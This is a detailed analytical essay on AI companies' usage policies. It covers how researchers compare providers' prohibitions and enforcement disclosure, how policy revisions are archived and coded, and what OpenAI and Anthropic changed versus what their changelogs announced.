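The result depends on how rarely an uncommitted provider would refuse. A public refusal can win praise and other customers, and a company may turn down a contract over price or legal risk and later credit its principles. If such motives raised an uncommitted provider's probability of refusing from 0.1 to 0.4, the belief would rise only to 64%. The same problem affects real cases, such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The calculation also assumes that, among providers of the same type, those with strict policies are no more likely to refuse than those without.

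### What makes a clause informative

Specific clauses deserve more weight than generic ones. All 30 policies that Klyman examined ban illegal content, so that ban can't help a reader distinguish those providers from one another, but a specific clause can. An auditor could check whether a qualified person reviews mortgage recommendations, as Anthropic requires, but wouldn't know what to look for under its ban on "spam", which the policy doesn't define. Even specific wording is weaker evidence if the provider copied it from another company, since the provider may have given it little thought.

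A clause is also more informative if an uncommitted provider would lose more by keeping to it than a committed one would. OpenAI's ban on training substitute models doesn't meet this condition, because a provider with no interest in safety would want it too. A ban on a profitable use that customers ask for is better evidence, as long as the provider enforces it against those customers.

A published rule is evidence of commitment only if outsiders can see whether the provider follows it. A banned user knows whether an appeal was answered, and the authorities can count the reports of child sexual abuse material they receive. But outsiders could not tell if a provider had stopped looking for spammers.

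Finally, for a rule to be evidence of commitment, the provider has to lose something by ignoring it. Usage policies set penalties for customers who break the rules, but rarely for the provider. Suppose a provider promised to decide every appeal within fourteen days, publish the number it decided late, and refund a month's fees to each user who waited longer. Copying that clause would be expensive for a company that didn't intend to staff an appeals desk.

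## Comparing providers' rules at one date

Several groups of researchers have compared usage policies as they stood at one date. This lets them measure how much each policy covers, how specific it is, and how much the provider discloses about enforcing it.

### What providers prohibit

Klyman's survey, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, covers 30 developers, and its list of policies dates from April 2024. For each developer, Klyman looked for restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's main model, and then in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. He read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it prohibited. On a second pass, he marked a use as prohibited only where the policy named it in nearly identical words. This produced a grid of 30 developers by 127 uses.

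Anthropic named the most uses, 69, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. Together named 7, and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, named 6. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, harm to children in 21, political content in 9 and weapons in only 7. Klyman saw the fact that more policies name misinformation than child sexual abuse material as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Another explanation is that all 30 policies include a general ban on illegal content, which already covers child sexual abuse material because it is illegal almost everywhere. A developer that wants to ban false statements has to list them, because they are mostly legal.

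A newer comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), covers fewer providers. It uses terms collected in November 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and sorts their rules into 15 broad categories. All five providers had rules on illegal activities, on violence and hate, on child safety and on abuse of the service itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules on weapons or on surveillance and criminal justice, and only Anthropic had one on critical infrastructure. The paper's table shows rules in all 15 categories for Anthropic, 13 for OpenAI, 10 for Google, 8 for DeepSeek and 7 for xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their policies since November 2025.

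Two providers with the same mark can have quite different rules. In the surveillance category, for instance, Anthropic barred systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI had a similar rule with the same exceptions, but it covered only workplaces and schools. A shop that used a model to infer its customers' emotions would have broken Anthropic's rule but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI's separate limits on profiling might have applied. Davidson and colleagues also found that Google's ten categories contained only a few specific clauses each.

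### Why a blank cell need not mean permission

Of the 75 cells in that table, 22 are blank. A blank cell does not necessarily mean that the activity is allowed.

Google's cell for weapons is blank, for example, but Google prohibits illegal activities, which in most countries include building a bomb. The nine policies in Klyman's survey that didn't name harm to children still prohibited its illegal forms.

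A rule may also appear in another document. Davidson and colleagues found no clause on professional advice in Google's generative AI policy, but found one in its wider terms for developers. A provider may also set a condition where another sets a ban. OpenAI's entry for compromising critical infrastructure is blank, yet the company required human review of high-stakes automated decisions in that area.

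Some blanks look like errors. DeepSeek's fraud cell is blank, although the accompanying text reports that all five providers had some language on fraud, deception or scams. Google's privacy and identity cell is blank, although the text describes Google rules against impersonation and against tracking people without their consent. Filling both cells would raise DeepSeek's total to 9 and Google's to 11, or Google's to 12 if the tracking rule also counted under surveillance. The order of the five providers would stay the same.

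A missing rule is more informative when the use is legal, because a general ban on illegal use doesn't cover it. OpenAI has no specific rule against sexually explicit content, which adults may lawfully create in many countries. The model may still refuse to produce it.

### How coding choices affect the ranking

Davidson and colleagues started with Anthropic's terms because they were the most comprehensive. They listed each clause, looked for it in the other four providers' terms, and added any clauses that Anthropic's terms lacked. They took the 15 categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. A provider is almost certain to cover categories taken from its own headings, so Anthropic's perfect score is partly a result of the method.

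The results depend on which rows the template includes. In 2024, DeepSeek's policy prohibited subverting state power and damaging the honour of the state, according to Klyman. A table built from DeepSeek's terms might have had a row for each prohibition, and Anthropic would probably have had blanks in both. Without the three rows that only Anthropic or OpenAI filled (critical infrastructure, weapons, and surveillance and criminal justice), Anthropic would have 12 marks out of 12, OpenAI 11, Google 10, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 7. Anthropic's lead over Google would shrink from five marks to two. Weapons belong in a study of safety, but the ranking depends too much on these three rows to support fine distinctions between providers.

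The template isn't the whole explanation, since Anthropic also came first in Klyman's count, and he drew his categories from all 30 policies. His method has its own bias, though, because overlapping categories make a detailed policy look broader than a short one. If one policy prohibits "fraud" and another prohibits phishing, pyramid schemes, fake reviews and forged documents, the second could get four marks and the first only one, although a ban on fraud arguably covers all four and more.

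Overlap and length also distort comparisons between pairs of policies. Klyman measured similarity as the share of the 127 uses on which two policies agree, counting a use that neither names as agreement. Together and the Technology Innovation Institute named 7 and 6 uses. Even if they had no rule in common, they would differ on only 13 uses, and their similarity would be

(127 − 13) / 127 ≈ 0.90.

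Anthropic's policy, with 69 uses, could contain every one of Together's 7 rules and still differ on 62 uses. The similarity would then be

(127 − 62) / 127 ≈ 0.51.

Two policies with nothing in common would therefore look far more alike than two policies where one contains the other. When policies are very short or very long, the measure mostly compares their length.

Researchers also have to decide which documents to read. *Terms of (Ab)Use*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. ChatGPT's terms were spread over seven documents, while Le Chat's were in one. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and the researchers found a page called "Copilot Terms of Use" only through a web search. AIAL included a linked document only if the provider clearly made it part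 of the terms. A team with a looser rule would read more pages and find more prohibitions, so two careful studies can disagree about the same provider.

Careful readers also disagree about the same page. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, had two people independently decide whether each of 13 companies met each of 100 criteria. They disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases (10.6%) and settled these by discussion. Davidson did the formal analysis for the five-provider comparison alone, so there is no such figure for it. If a second reader had disagreed at the same rate, about eight of the 75 cells would have been in dispute. That could easily have changed the order of Google, DeepSeek and xAI, which are only one to three marks apart, but it would have been unlikely to move Anthropic or OpenAI below xAI.

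A single team can also contradict itself. One of AIAL's tables records human involvement in moderation for Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, and another records none for the same four. The accompanying text supports the first table.

### Notice and responsibility

AIAL coded the six services using a fixed list of mostly multiple-choice questions, some of which concerned how providers announce changes. All six providers said they could change the terms at any time and would give consumers 30 days to accept the new terms or leave. They also said they could change the service without notice. For Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, AIAL treated the usage policy as part of the terms. If the notice period covers the usage policy, a provider has to warn consumers 30 days before adding a definition of spam, but can lower the threshold for blocking a suspected spammer without notice.

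AIAL also found that all six providers held users responsible for both their inputs and the model's outputs, and that none accepted liability for outputs. All six could suspend or terminate an account for a violation, but none specified which violations lead to which sanction.

Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025) found much the same allocation in an older study, *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*. In a pilot project connected with CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, they read the terms of 13 services that generate text, images, audio or video, including services from China, South Korea and Russia. They did this between January and March 2023, concentrating on copyright and data protection. In every case, the provider made the user liable if an output infringed copyright. OpenAI also required ChatGPT users to cover any liability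 it incurred through their use of the service.

Edwards and colleagues argue that providers present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a website that hosts other people's posts. They call this the "platformisation paradigm" and reject the comparison, because a host stores what its users wrote, whereas an AI provider's own model produces the output. Their objection applies to usage policies too. Holding a user responsible is reasonable if they asked the model for a threatening letter, but less so if they asked for a firm letter and the model added the threat. Edwards and colleagues also suspect that many of these clauses are partly or wholly invalid in consumer contracts.

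The samples are small, but the allocation of responsibility was so uniform that it reveals little about any one provider.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023, found that 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies and 2 justified enforcement to users. By May 2024, according to Klyman, 10 of 14 developers disclosed at least some high-level details of enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal, and 7 disclosed whether they gave users a reason.

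A change of method explains some of the improvement. In 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports, and several companies used them to disclose how they enforced their policies. For the 2025 edition, only 7 of the 23 companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

The 2025 edition has five questions on usage policies. They cover who may use the model, which uses are allowed, how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region. The 13 companies scored 69% on average, which is high compared with the 41% they averaged on the whole index. But Wan and colleagues report that every company earned the points for permitted users and permitted uses, which are the basic content of a usage policy. The 13 companies earned 45 of 65 possible points,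 and 26 of the 45 came from those two questions. On enforcement and regional differences, they earned

45 − 26 = 19

of 39 possible points, or 49%. Only Anthropic earned all five points. Meta earned none beyond the basic two.

Wan and colleagues replaced the earlier questions on reasons and appeals with the ones on frequency and regional differences, so these scores don't extend the earlier figures. That makes it harder to track reasons and appeals, which matter most to someone who has lost an account.

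Set beside the count of prohibitions, the scores show that a provider can have many rules and disclose little about them:

| Provider | Categories with a rule, of 15 (Davidson and colleagues) | Disclosure about the usage policy (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 13 | 60% |
| Google | 10 | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 8 | 60% |
| xAI | 7 | 60% |

OpenAI had rules in nearly twice as many categories as xAI but scored the same on disclosure. With five questions, each answer is worth 20 percentage points, so OpenAI and Google differ by one answer.

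Wan and colleagues count OpenAI among the companies that have become less open about enforcement. For the 2024 edition, OpenAI pointed to a technical document on its GPT-4 model, which described human reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The corresponding document for its o3 model, used in 2025, mentions only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may violate the policies. The comparison may be too harsh, because the information may have moved to another page. OpenAI describes its enforcement in some detail on a separate page about transparency and content moderation, which AIAL lists among ChatGPT's European terms.

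Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models. It found that the leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, while the rest had made limited progress. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of most other misuse remains unknown.

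### What a single date leaves out

Comparing policies at one date doesn't show whether a provider is tightening or loosening its rules. In April 2024, OpenAI was one of seven developers, out of 30 in Klyman's survey, that prohibited weapons-related content, so it looked strict by comparison. But three months earlier, it had deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses. The survey's grid doesn't show that deletion because it includes only the rules in force in April.

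Two snapshots by different researchers also can't be joined into a trend. OpenAI had 46 of 127 prohibitions in 2024 and 13 of 15 categories in 2025, but the units differ, so the figures don't show whether its policy grew. To measure change, the same team has to ask the same questions twice. Edwards and colleagues lacked the time and technology to study changes in general, but they looked at the privacy policies again at the end of 2023. Providers had updated 12 of the 13, and all 12 now included more about users' rights over their data. Between the two reviews, Italy's data protection authority had acted against ChatGPT. Edwards and colleagues think this made the industry take notice, which is plausible, but two dates are too few to separate the regulator's influence from other causes.

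Comparing texts also can't establish what providers enforce. xAI had a rule on child safety when users of its Grok model generated sexualised images of children, and OpenAI and Anthropic launched health products in January 2026 despite cautious terms on medical use. According to Klyman, Google told the researchers behind the 2024 index that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy, but his survey still counted that policy's prohibitions in full. Google may have acted against some users who broke that policy under its general terms of service, but a comparison of usage policies would miss that too.

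## Tracking policy revisions over time

To tell whether a provider is tightening or loosening its rules, a researcher needs every version of its usage policy, in order, and a consistent way to describe each change. No published study appears to have coded successive versions of AI usage policies the way contract scholars coded software licences. But researchers have tracked revisions to related documents, including AI companies' privacy policies and safety frameworks, and most of their methods would work on usage policies.

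### Collecting the versions

The first problem is finding old versions. OpenAI links to the previous version from its current policy, but many companies keep only the latest text online. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of six romantic AI platforms, found that only Grok gave access to its earlier terms of service. So researchers rely on outside archives, such as the Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages at irregular intervals.

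Open Terms Archive, a free software project, collects versions of policies as they appear. According to its *Main concepts*, the software fetches each page several times a day and saves a raw copy. It selects the part of the page that contains the terms, then removes leftovers such as adverts and navigation links, and elements that change constantly, such as tracking codes. If the remaining text differs from the last version, the software records a new one.

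Someone has to write the settings for each page, and a mistake in them can look like a policy revision. If the settings miss a section, that section first appears in the archive when a volunteer corrects them, even though the provider hasn't changed it. Open Terms Archive's *Technical upgrades* describes how the software then uses the corrected settings to extract the text again from the latest raw copy and labels the result a technical upgrade. The next comparison starts from the complete text. Tracking can also fail altogether if a page moves or the site blocks the software, according to Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance*.

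Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection would be a good starting point for a study of usage policies. According to the project, the law school clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the collection to monitor AI services' compliance with draft regulation, and volunteers later took it over. It tracked 141 documents from 48 services twice a day from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025. Contributors can also write memos on significant changes. For example, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) summarises one revision of OpenAI's usage policy but does not code the changes.

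The collection ends before the revisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in November 2026. It also covers the European Union and China from a server in London, so it may miss wording that a provider shows only to Americans.

A researcher can date a policy change only to the interval between two archived copies, so frequent copies matter. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) reconstructed the rules of 5,225 Reddit communities from Wayback Machine copies, some of them up to six months apart, and calculated the uncertainty in each date. If an archive saved a usage policy on 1 March and 1 September, and the provider's bans rose in June, the copies can't show whether the new wording came before or after the increase. An effective date on the policy solves this, as long as the provider updates it every time the wording changes.

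### Finding and coding the changes

Software can find the sentences that changed between versions of a policy. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) split each version into sentences and ignored exact matches. They paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new sentence that had not already been paired. If the similarity score was above 0.5, they labelled the pair a modification. Otherwise, they labelled the old sentence a deletion. They counted any leftover new sentences as additions.

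Compared character by character, the score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total in both sentences. If a provider changed "Users may not send spam." to "Users may send spam.", the score would be

2 × 20 / (24 + 20) ≈ 0.91.

The method would label this reversal a modification, as it would a corrected typo. A person has to decide what the change means.

For usage policies, four codes would cover most cases:

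| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Stricter | The new text prohibits or requires more, or sets a heavier sanction |
| Looser | The new text prohibits or requires less, or sets a lighter sanction |
| Clearer | The old text already led to the same result, and the new text spells it out |
| Cosmetic | Only the layout, numbering or phrasing changed |

Each row of the coding sheet would also record the old and new wording, whether the rule binds users or the provider, whether the changelog mentions the change, and any doubt about how to code the change.

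*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI companies' safety frameworks, counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the people responsible, how strongly it binds, what the company has to disclose, or the consequence.

Here are two invented clauses. The first goes from "Do not send spam" to "Do not send spam, meaning bulk messages to people who have not agreed to receive them". The second goes from "A qualified person must review every decision on credit, housing or jobs" to "A qualified person should review every decision with serious effects, such as those on credit or jobs". A coder could fill in the sheet like this:

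| Change | What it alters | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Spam gets a definition | Possibly scope | Clearer, with doubt |
| "Must" becomes "should" | How strongly the rule binds | Looser |
| Three named areas become all serious effects | Scope | Stricter |

The first row is uncertain because of cases like the chair seller who emails 20,000 strangers. The definition makes the rule stricter if the provider's reviewers used to allow such mailings, but only clearer if they already treated them as spam. The text doesn't show which they did.

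The second clause needs two rows because the revision strengthens it in one way and weakens it in another. It now covers decisions on insurance, for example, but only recommends the review. Dropping "housing" makes no difference, since "such as" introduces examples and losing a home is clearly a serious effect. Under Zhu's rules, removing an item from a list that begins with "including" would be material, because such a list defines the scope. Zhu codes a change in both directions as a weakening and flags it as mixed, but using separate rows keeps that choice from affecting the totals.

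Two people should code each change independently. Tao and colleagues' two coders agreed on 92.8% of edits, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). But the coders were sorting edits by topic, and most of the edits were additions that came in groups, which made the task easier. Coders would probably agree less often about whether a rule had become stricter. In *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026), a study of rule changes in three open-source software communities, the first author initially marked 24 of 265 changes as ambiguous, even though the task was only to sort them by their role in running the project.

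The reasons for a policy change are harder to find than the change itself. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 92 open-source projects' policies on AI-written contributions. Developers normally attach a message to each edit, but only 31 of the 196 recorded edits had messages that clearly explained the change. AI providers rarely publish even that much about individual edits to their usage policies.

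### Why counting revisions misleads

Automated trackers make policy changes easy to count, but many of the changes they log leave the rules as they were. ConductAtlas first copied OpenAI's usage policy on 11 May 2026. By 29 July it had logged five changes, none of which altered a rule.

ConductAtlas (2026) logged the first of five changes to OpenAI's policy page on 23 May, when the options in the page's language menu changed. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the menu disappeared on 25 June, and its return was logged four days later. On 26 July, ConductAtlas recorded "2 sentences modified" in a text that it also described as identical before and after. The last record, dated 29 July, again concerned the language menu and the page header. If each change counted as a revision, five in 79 days would amount to about 23 a year. Three of the records list an effective date, although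 OpenAI had not issued a new policy.

ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a similar false alarm for Anthropic's policy on 6 March. The only difference it found was a repeated heading, "Anthropic Usage Policy", missing from the later copy. The tracker saved the two copies three minutes apart, so its settings may have changed rather than Anthropic's page.

ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes a check meant to prevent this. The tracker computes a digital fingerprint of each copy, which changes if even one character does. If the fingerprint is new, the tracker compares the texts to rule out changes in page elements unrelated to the policy. It still recorded the language menus as changes. ConductAtlas rated all six changes "low" in severity and explained that the rules were the same, so readers can tell what happened from the records, but not from a count of them.

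Filtering by severity would help. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* rated Anthropic's real revision, which it detected on 9 October, as "medium". But the tracker's labels can't replace coding by hand. When OpenAI added a language menu to its service terms in May, ConductAtlas labelled the direction of the change "positive".

Counting version numbers can miss revisions, because a company can change a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine cases in which AI companies replaced a safety framework at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta's replacement file narrowed the whole framework by deleting the words "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equal the most capable ones.

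The number of changes also depends on whether one counts revisions, blocks of edits or material changes. When Anthropic revised its safety framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, it published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. The redline had 15 separate blocks of edits, but Zhu found only five material changes among them.

### How AI companies' privacy policies changed

Tao and colleagues were the first to study how AI providers' privacy policies changed over time. They used the Wayback Machine to collect 74 versions of privacy policies from 11 providers in five countries, along with 115 supplemental documents, such as help articles and data-processing terms, up to August 2025. After removing page footers, failed downloads and duplicate copies, they compared consecutive versions and found 3,463 edits, which they sorted by topic.

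The sample is uneven, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI accounting for 56 of the 74 policy versions. For Google and Meta, Tao and colleagues used only AI-specific documents because the main privacy policies cover the whole company.

The policies averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the 2,178-word average for general software in 2019, and they grew slightly over time. They also became harder to read. Tao and colleagues used a formula to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs, and the median rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, which corresponds to the later years of university. The median for general software in 2019 was 13.2.

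By one measure, the policies became less vague. The share of sentences containing a word such as "might" or "sometimes" fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025, compared with 72% in policies for general software in 2021. The number of such words per policy still rose from around 200 to around 300, because the policies got longer.

Tao and colleagues caution that the older figures are a historical baseline. Other companies' policies may also have grown since 2019, so AI may not explain the whole difference. The yearly figures combine edits to existing policies with new policies. For instance, Alibaba's first policy in the sample dates from January 2025.

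Most edits concerned what data the provider collects and how it uses them. Some small edits changed the meaning a lot. OpenAI removed "may" from "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a statement of practice, and later put it back. Mistral changed its claim that it used "best practices" to filter personal data to "good practices". Other edits made the policies less specific. OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law", so that one section could cover several states.

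To find out what prompted the revisions, Tao and colleagues compared the revision dates with the dates of 18 events. Revisions often coincided with product launches. When Mistral launched a product in December 2023, it replaced a statement that it collected no private or customer data with a description of the data it did collect. Revisions tended to come some time after regulators' actions. OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using personal data one month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court in August 2024 over the use of X posts to train Grok. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had no visible effect on American providers' policies.

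Tao and colleagues present these as correlations, and timing alone is weak evidence when revisions are frequent. xAI's policy went through eight revisions in 20 months. If those had fallen at random, the chance of at least one in the three months after any given event would be roughly

1 − (1 − 3/20)⁸ ≈ 0.73.

What xAI changed is better evidence than when it did so, since the new section dealt with European law.

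These findings may not hold for usage policies, which Tao and colleagues deliberately left out. A privacy policy describes what the provider does with personal data. When a provider launches a voice feature that stores recordings, the old privacy policy becomes inaccurate, and data protection law gives the company a strong reason to fix it. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million partly over insufficient disclosure. The usage policy can stay as it is, because a ban on fraud applies to voice as well as text. Usage policies may therefore follow product launches less closely.

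Two of the findings suggest precautions. Providers moved parts of their privacy policies into other documents, as xAI did with European privacy rights in February 2025, so a coder should check whether a deleted rule has moved before coding the deletion as a loosening. Providers also seem to have borrowed wording. xAI and Alibaba described user feedback in nearly the same words as Anthropic had earlier, so a coder should check new rules in a usage policy against earlier versions of competitors' policies.

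### How companies announce changes

A provider can revise its policy with a month's notice or with none. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) proposes a preliminary framework for classifying how providers introduce revisions. It covers how far in advance the provider told users, through which channel (a public announcement, an email, a notice in the app, or only the policy itself), and whether users could consent or opt out.

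The researchers tried the framework on 14 updates by YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mostly from the second half of 2025. Seven took effect without advance notice. Changes to community guidelines most resemble usage policy revisions, and three of the four came without notice, including LinkedIn's ban on political adverts. These counts don't give reliable rates, because the researchers picked examples to illustrate different kinds of disclosure. They also misclassified at least one update, listing a YouTube privacy change under 30 days or more of notice, although YouTube announced it on 29 July and it took effect 15 days later, on 13 August. The framework doesn't yet cover AI providers but would be easy to apply to them.

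Notice of a revision is of limited use if it leaves out what changed. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30% of these, and for another 34% they named the subject but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, which its changelog described as "adjusting the update cadence".

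Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies gave an account of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. They left out the two kinds of change entirely at similar rates, 33% and 30%, but were more likely to be vague about the unfavourable ones.

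These figures have some weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The first pass and the reliability checks used Claude models, which Anthropic makes, so Anthropic's models were used to code changes to its own framework. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on which changes counted as announced fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The rates also depend on how finely a coder divides the text. When changes are grouped by section, the share not clearly identified in the accounts falls from 64% to 49%.

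A company may have more reason to play down a weakening of its own commitments than a relaxed rule for its customers, who might welcome the change. Anyone studying usage policies should still compare the full texts and use the changelog only to see which changes the provider chose to mention.

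## What OpenAI and Anthropic changed and what they announced

OpenAI and Anthropic have described most of their revisions in a changelog, a help page or a post, which anyone with the old texts can check. The changes they announced were generally real, but both companies also made changes that their summaries left out, and OpenAI has rarely mentioned when it loosened a rule. The table lists the main revisions. For November 2022, it relies only on OpenAI's description.

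| In effect | Provider | Announced change | Observed change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Monitoring replaces registration of applications | As announced | Looser for developers |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Clearer text, more guidance for particular services | Ban on "military and warfare" removed, use of weapons added | Mainly looser |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Named high-risk uses, new disclosure duties | As announced, but warnings no longer among the sanctions | Mainly stricter |
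| September 2025 | Anthropic | Rules for AI agents, new political rules | As announced, plus a rewritten weapons clause | Both |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | One set of policies for all products | One list for every user | Stricter where a rule reached new users |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Mostly clarifications | Longer weapons rules, no specific ban on personalised campaigning, sanctions on suspicion | Both |
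| November 2026 | OpenAI | Clarified rules on training, minors and high-stakes uses, new approval requirements | As announced, plus a narrower rule on licensed advice | Both |

### OpenAI's changelog since 2021

OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries. Nine predate the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and five cover the four years since. OpenAI logged revisions less often as it grew, whereas the software study found that larger and growing companies were more willing to change their terms. But the later entries cover bigger rewrites, so the drop in entries doesn't show that OpenAI changed its policies less.

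OpenAI described the revision as making the rules clearer in three of those last five entries, and did not mention in any of the five that it now allows something it used to prohibit. The last entries in which it announced a relaxation date from autumn 2022, when it stopped checking applications before launch. On 25 October it stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application, as long as they complied with its policies. Fifteen days later it dropped registration and promised "a combination of automated and manual methods" to find violations.

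A registration form would have shown OpenAI that an application wrote sales emails before the chair seller sent any, but a spammer could have lied on the form. Monitoring covers how people actually use the model, but it catches only what the classifiers and reviewers can recognise. The November entry is the only one of the fourteen that describes how OpenAI looks for violations, so it is the changelog's clearest case of a revision that went with a change in enforcement. It does not show how much monitoring OpenAI did, so fewer obligations for developers could have meant better detection or simply less work for OpenAI.

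### The deletion of "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported that a rewrite had removed the military example. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions only clearer wording and more service-specific guidance.

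OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix gave The Intercept two explanations. Felix first described "Don't harm others" as a broad principle that people can easily grasp, but declined to say whether it ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Felix wrote that the goal of the revision was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Because that goal went beyond clearer wording, OpenAI's own account supports coding the change as a loosening.

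Experts who compared the texts for The Intercept agreed. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University, thought the shift to "weapons" left room to support military operations through work that didn't directly involve developing weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a move from a clear ban toward flexibility and legal compliance, and pointed out that developing weapons and waging war can be lawful. The rewrite did tighten the weapons example, which now covered use as well as development.

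It is much less clear that OpenAI's conduct changed that week. In 2023 the company declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its service suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. If OpenAI tolerated that use, the revision brought the policy into line with existing practice by removing the ban.

By October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons, including conventional ones, and allowed national security and intelligence uses only with the company's approval. The approval requirement replaced a flat ban with case-by-case decisions that outsiders can't see in the policy's text.

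### One policy for every product

OpenAI has reorganised its rules several times. In February 2023 it combined its separate policies on use cases and content. In January 2024 it added guidance for particular services, and in October 2025 it returned to a single set of rules for all services.

Such a merger can widen a rule without changing its wording, because a condition written for developers may now apply to someone who only uses the chatbot. For example, the October 2025 list, which applied to everyone, prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Read literally, that covered both a company with a legal-advice chatbot and someone who used ChatGPT to advise a neighbour about a lease. It was unclear whether the rule also covered people who asked about their own lease, because the policy didn't specify who "provides"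 advice that ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI's changelog does not date revisions consistently. Two copies of this version show that OpenAI had posted the text by 3 October 2025, but the changelog entry gives the date it took effect, 29 October. The entry for the next revision gives the publication date, 21 October 2026, although the rules took effect on 20 November. Anyone using the changelog's dates to look for a jump in bans after new rules took effect would start a month early in 2026.

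In the first copy, OpenAI also mistakenly wrote that it holds people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services. By 7 November it had corrected this to "inappropriate use" without changing the effective date or adding a changelog entry. The correction is trivial, but it shows that OpenAI does not always log its edits to the policy. The October 2025 policy linked to a help page for an explanation, but OpenAI has since reused that page to describe the November 2026 revision.

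### OpenAI's November 2026 revision

The current text has at least ten material changes or clarifications compared with the October 2025 text. The last column shows how the changelog and OpenAI's summary page describe each one.

| Subject | Change in the text | Direction | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training substitute models | New section in the usage policy | Stricter | "Clarified" |
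| Extracting a model's protected reasoning | New ban | Stricter | None |
| Licensed advice | Covers only building or offering AI tools that advise others | Looser | None |
| Professional credentials | New ban on implying that the AI holds them | Stricter | None |
| High-stakes uses | "Decisions" became "actions", and the list of areas became open-ended | Stricter | "Clarified" |
| Child sexual abuse | Sextortion and supporting conduct now named | Clearer | "Clarified" |
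| Reports to the authorities | "Child endangerment" became "child sexual abuse conduct" | Looser | "Clarified" |
| Law enforcement uses | Need OpenAI's approval | Stricter | Announced |
| Exceptions to the rules | Possible for approved partners, case by case | Looser | Mentioned only for national security |
| Services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models | Need OpenAI's approval | Stricter | Announced |

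The rule on licensed advice narrowed. It now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice without a licensed professional. The company with the legal chatbot still breaks it, but the person who helps a neighbour with a lease no longer does, although other rules or the law may still apply. OpenAI also tightened the same bullet by forbidding users to state or imply that the AI has professional credentials. Neither the changelog nor the summary page mentions either change. On a generous reading, they fall under the clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses", although the advice rule is in a different part of the policy.

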